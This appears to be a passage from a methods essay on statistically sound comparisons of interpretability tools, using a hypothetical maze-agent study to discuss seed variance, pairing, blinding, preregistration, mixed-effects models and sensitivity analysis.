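The easiest way to get agents of different skill is to save checkpoints during training, one when an agent completes 70% of new mazes and another when it completes 95%. But by the second checkpoint the agent has also trained on more mazes, so its data coverage has changed too. Other properties may not change steadily with training. In *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022) trained groups of agents on three Atari games, then altered the games, for instance by removing a shelter in Space Invaders, and measured how similarly the agents in each group acted. The similarity did not rise steadily with training, so a trend between two checkpoints may reverse at a third.

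Researchers can also match agents after training. They might pair a strong agent with a weak one from the same cell, so that both had the same kind of training. But whatever made one seed stronger may also have made its network easier to read. Pairing agents with equal scores holds competence constant, but the agents may still differ in other ways. Avery and colleagues found that agents trained with DQN, a common algorithm, performed well but often acted differently from each other when the game changed. An agent picked for its high score was probably also lucky, so researchers should measure its competence again on new mazes.

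The third option is to handicap an agent, for example by replacing a fifth of its moves with random ones. Its weights stay the same, which rules out differences in training. But an agent that has learned the task but makes some random moves is different from one that has only half learned it, and a tool may give different results for the two.

A handicap can also remove something other than what the researchers intended. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two groups of agents to pick up a ball on a small grid. One group had a memory. The other had the same network, but its memory was blank at every step, and it succeeded 28 percentage points less often. Telling the second group how many steps had passed restored 24 of the 28 points. The handicap had hurt these agents mostly by removing their count of the steps, rather than their memory of what they had seen.

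Since the three approaches have different flaws, agreement between two of them is much better evidence than either alone. If A's lead shrinks at early checkpoints and also under random moves, a lack of competence is a plausible cause.

### How many agents, environments and repeats

When researchers test one tool on S agents, each from its own seed, in E environments, with n repeats of each combination, the earlier formula for the variance of a mean score gains two terms for environments:

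σ_S²/S + σ_E²/E + σ_SE²/(SE) + σ_ε²/(SEn).

Here σ_S is the standard deviation between seeds and σ_E is the standard deviation between environments. The third term covers agents that do unusually well or badly in particular environments, and σ_ε is the variation between repeats with the same agent and environment. Coverage and difficulty have no terms because the researchers chose their levels and make no claim about other levels.

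If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds and 20 points across repeats, and environments add no variation, then 1,000 repeats on one agent give a standard error of √(100 + 400/1,000), or 10.0 points. Running 100 repeats on each of ten agents trained from different seeds gives √(100/10 + 400/1,000), or 3.2 points. The second study is about three times as precise with the same total number of repeats.

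Environments matter in the same way. If results vary between environments with a standard deviation of 8 points, testing the ten agents in a single environment gives a standard error of 8.6. Spreading the same 1,000 repeats over five environments reduces it to 4.8. Researchers who leave out this variation treat the environments they happened to pick as the only ones that matter. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) calls this the fixed-effect fallacy and describes how two experimenters with different lists of nouns and verbs could reach opposite conclusions, both statistically significant.

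Reveron-Fonseca estimated each source of variation in a comparison between agents with and without a memory, using 30 pairs of agents and 64 maps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap in success, an evaluation would need 11 pairs for a 10-point gap and 43 for a 5-point gap. Evaluating each agent three times instead of once would reduce the 43 pairs only to 36, because most of the variation was between seeds.

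The choice of outcome made a bigger difference. With a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task, detecting a 10-point gap would take 93 pairs. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved agents, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 that had a memory. Some measures in interpretability are about as noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained four variants of a sparse autoencoder with three seeds each, and on two standard scores the choice of variant accounted for only about 10% of the variance.

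A pilot study can provide the numbers for the formula, but those numbers can be misleading. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) points out that a method that always fails varies little between seeds, so a pilot in the hardest cell might make very few agents seem sufficient. A small pilot can also miss the rare agents that perform terribly. In one of Patterson and colleagues' examples, about 5% of agents did so, and a sample of ten had a 60% chance of including none of them. The confidence interval would then be too narrow and too optimistic.

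### Running both tools on every agent

Some agents are easier to interpret than others with any tool. Running both tools on the same agents, known as pairing, removes that shared difference from the comparison. For agent i, the difference in scores is

Dᵢ = (μᴬ − μᴮ) + (dᵢᴬ − dᵢᴮ) + noise,

where μ is a tool's average score and dᵢ is how much better or worse than expected the tool does on this agent. A general advantage of agent i would raise both scores equally, so it cancels. The dᵢ terms don't cancel. They are the method-by-seed interaction, which arises when one agent suits tool A and another suits tool B.

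*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows that pairing n seeds lowers the variance of the estimated difference by 2/n times the covariance between the two scores. Pairing therefore doesn't help if the scores are uncorrelated, and it increases the variance if they are negatively correlated. In a simulated economy with and without a basic income, the 95% interval for the change in wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing. Treating the same runs as independent widened it to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

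In the maze study, suppose the standard deviation between agents is 10 points for each tool's scores and 7 points for the difference between the tools, and the standard deviation between repeats on the same agent is 20 points. If both tools are tested on the same ten agents, with 100 repeats per tool on each agent, the standard error of A's lead is 2.4 points. It would be 4.6 if each tool had its own ten agents. With shared agents, increasing the 100 repeats to 10,000 lowers the standard error only to 2.2, because the difference between the tools still varies from agent to agent. Spreading the original total of 1,000 repeats per tool over 40 shared agents lowers it to 1.4.

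The interaction between method and network can be large. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) used two methods to predict the effect of replacing each component with its average in five small networks trained from different seeds. Predictions from attribution patching correlated with the measured effects at between −0.63 and +0.59, depending on the network. Those from integrated gradients correlated at above 0.9995 in every network, so the gap between the methods varied from 0.41 to 1.63. McCann explains that the integrated gradients calculation equals the measured effect by construction, so its score is no achievement. But the example still shows that the gap found by pairing methods on one network can depend heavily on which network is used.

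The maze researchers can use pairing and still follow the advice in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) to randomise as many sources of variation as possible. They can vary the seeds, data order and mazes from one agent to the next, while keeping them the same for both tools on each agent.

### Blinding the scorers

The investigator should not know which cell an agent came from, and nobody who scores an answer should know which tool produced it. In the maze study, a program calculates the score from the predicted percentages, so there is little room for bias. If a person or a language model judges written descriptions, the researchers should first put the descriptions in a standard form, remove phrases that reveal the tool, such as "feature 3,012", and shuffle them. They can then test the blinding by asking the judge to guess which tool produced each description,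 and it has failed if the guesses are clearly better than chance.

Szablewski and colleagues blinded part of their study. For activation oracles and steering, an investigator who didn't know the planted behaviour wrote a hypothesis, and a separate judge graded it. They scored the logit lens directly from its output, so its scores aren't comparable with those of the other tools.

The best evidence that blinding matters comes from other sciences. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) compared 83 pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology, with one blind and one nonblind experiment in each pair. The nonblind experiment reported the larger effect in 63% of pairs, and nonblind effects were about 27% larger on average. The estimate is imprecise, and researchers who use blinding may be more careful in other ways too. Language-model judges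 may have different biases from human observers.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration means recording the analysis plan before seeing the results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) shows how much freedom researchers have without it. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that works out who receives something in a sentence, using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published implementations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about its size and the layers it mainly uses. Two analyses chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common attributed it to late ones.

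The 73.2% figure depends on which settings count as reasonable, and just over half of the analyses that produced a circuit used the same metric, one of four. The study also covers only one model and one task. Even so, a researcher who tried a few settings and reported the most convincing circuit could have supported either account.

For the maze study, the plan should include the estimand, the main score, the number of agents, the settings of each tool, the statistical test, and the smallest difference worth acting on, here 5 points. Setting that threshold in the plan stops researchers from presenting a trivial difference as a success. Reveron-Fonseca's plan required agents with a memory to score 15 points higher than equally large agents that had only a clock. They scored 3.3 points higher (corrected p = 0.041), so Reveron-Fonseca reported the prediction as unsupported.

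A plan can also include a stopping condition. A preliminary stage of *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) required the model to pass a strict behavioural test before a blinded causal test. The model failed, so that stage ended without the blinded test. The study's main causal test came later.

Preregistration doesn't make the chosen analysis correct, so researchers should name one main analysis, run several reasonable alternatives, and report them all. When they have to depart from the plan, they should record the date and whether they had already seen the affected result, as Mahale did.

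### The mixed-effects model

In the full maze study, each investigator works with ten sets of recorded mazes for each agent and repeats each set twice. That gives 20 scores per tool and agent, which are not independent because they share an agent and some share a maze set. A mixed-effects model accounts for this by combining fixed effects, for the factors the researchers chose, with random effects, for the agents and mazes they sampled:

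Y = β₀ + β₁M + β₂C + β₃D + β₄MC + β₅MD + β₆CD + β₇MCD + aₛ + tₛM + bₑ + rₑM + gₛₑ + ε.

M is +½ for tool A and −½ for tool B, and C and D use the same coding for coverage and difficulty. When each of the four combinations of coverage and difficulty has the same number of agents, β₁ is the estimand, A's average lead over B across those combinations. The coefficients β₄, β₅ and β₇ show how this lead depends on coverage and difficulty. Agent s has a general advantage aₛ and an effect tₛ on A's lead, and bₑ and rₑ are the corresponding terms for maze set e. The term gₛₑ is the effect of a particular combination of agent and maze set, and ε is the remaining noise.

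It is easy to leave out tₛ, but the model would then assume that A's lead is the same for every agent, and the standard error would be too small. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises adding such terms, called random slopes, whenever the condition varies within a unit, unless the software fails to fit the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used a similar model with participants in place of agents and questions in place of maze sets, and a logistic version for yes-or-no outcomes.

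A simpler analysis is a useful check. The researchers average the 20 scores for each tool and agent, subtract B's average from A's for each agent, and run a sign-flip test on the 48 differences. If the tools were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the test switches the signs at random many times and counts how often the average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

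### Reporting each cell

The study might produce these results (the numbers are made up):

| Cell | No tool | Tool A | Tool B | A − B (95% interval) | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, easy | 88 | 90 | 87 | +3 (−3 to +9) | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Broad, hard | 66 | 80 | 69 | +11 (+5 to +17) | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Narrow, easy | 58 | 74 | 67 | +7 (+1 to +13) | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| Narrow, hard | 61 | 60 | 63 | −3 (−9 to +3) | 0.29 | 0.59 |

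A's average lead is 4.5 points, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 7.2. A is probably better on average for this mix of agents, but the lead is smaller than the 5 points in the plan. Someone who works only with narrowly trained agents on hard tasks has no reason to choose A, and may not need either tool.

The study tests four cells, so the last column uses Holm's correction. This multiplies the smallest p-value by 4, the next smallest by 3 and so on, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. After correction, only the broad, hard cell is significant. Patterson and colleagues also recommend making fewer comparisons.

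The first and third rows are only weak evidence that A's lead on easy mazes depends on coverage. One uncorrected p-value is below 0.05 and the other is not, but the two leads differ by 4 points, with a standard error of 3.9. On hard mazes, the leads differ by 14 points with the same standard error, which is much stronger evidence that coverage matters there.

Pooling results can even reverse a comparison. In Mahale's pooled data, circuits from the search gave less consistent statements than random circuits of the same sizes, with disagreement rates of 73% and 68%. Among circuits of equal size, those from the search were more consistent, with a disagreement rate of 27% against 42% for random circuits. The random circuits had looked consistent in the pooled data because very large ones always led to the same statement.

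### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Pairing removes confounding from differences between agents, but not from differences in how researchers treat the tools. Patterson and colleagues warn that people know their own method best and spend the most time tuning it. The maze researchers should therefore try the same number of settings for each tool, on separate agents that they exclude from the results.

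When pairing is impossible, sensitivity analysis can show how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the result. One common measure is the E-value. If RR is the ratio of the two success rates, then

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the example from *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018), a ratio of 1.3 gives an E-value of 1.92. A confounder associated with both the treatment and the outcome by ratios of 1.92 each could explain the whole result, but a weaker one could not.

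In the earlier comparison of planted rules, one tool recovered 78% and the other 51%, a ratio of 1.53, which gives an E-value of 2.43. Easy rules were four times as common among the first tool's agents as among the second's, and the first tool recovered easy rules three times as often as hard ones. Both ratios exceed 2.43, so difficulty could account for the first tool's whole lead, and in this example it accounted for more than that. Researchers who had not recorded difficulty could still have asked whether ratios of 2.43 or more were plausible.

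An E-value doesn't show whether such a confounder exists. It can also look reassuring when the data contain very few independent choices of tool. If two teams each use their own tool on 100 agents, there are only two independent choices. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adapts a related measure, the robustness value, for treatments that whole groups share.

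### Cost, premature rigour and a minimum design

This design requires training many agents, which is often feasible when the agents are small. Reveron-Fonseca trained and tested 188 agents on one laptop in about 30 hours. The 48 maze agents would take about 32 GPU-hours if they trained as quickly as those of Ramanauskas and Şimşek. Running the investigators may take more compute, since three investigators working 20 times on each agent makes 2,880 runs. Most researchers can't train even a dozen copies of a large language model from scratch, but they can fine-tune several copies of one model and limit their claims to models that share that starting point.

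Strict rules are premature for exploratory work while the field is still working out what to measure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts studies that aim to generate hypotheses, and doesn't require every paper to use its formal notation. But a paper that recommends one tool over another is no longer just exploratory, so the strict rules should apply to it. Researchers who follow a plan can still make discoveries. Reveron-Fonseca added several of the most informative comparisons with a clock after seeing some results, and labelled them exploratory.

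A small study can still avoid the worst mistakes:

1. Train eight agents, two in each of the four cells.
2. Run tool A, tool B and an investigator without a tool ten times on each agent, which takes 240 runs.
3. Hide the name of the tool from anyone who scores the answers.
4. Write a one-page plan with the estimand, the main score and the smallest difference that matters.
5. Publish the results for all eight agents.

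Measuring how much identically trained agents vary requires at least two agents per cell. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models in 16 configurations. With one seed per configuration, the statistical model had as many coefficients as observations, so the noise could not be estimated directly. Inferring it from the effects themselves gave a standard error of 0.0102, while repeated runs implied about 0.0018 for the same comparison.

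Under the earlier assumptions, the eight-agent study would estimate A's lead to within about 11 points either way, compared with 2.7 for the full design, so it could detect only a large difference. A much smaller study would not be worth running, because with five agents a two-sided sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, even if A wins every time.

When a fair comparison would take too many resources, Patterson and colleagues suggest that researchers testing their own tool put it at a disadvantage. For example, a group could give the investigator using its tool half as many steps as the one using the rival tool. If the group's tool still wins, the difference in steps can't explain the lead, but the group learns very little if its tool loses.
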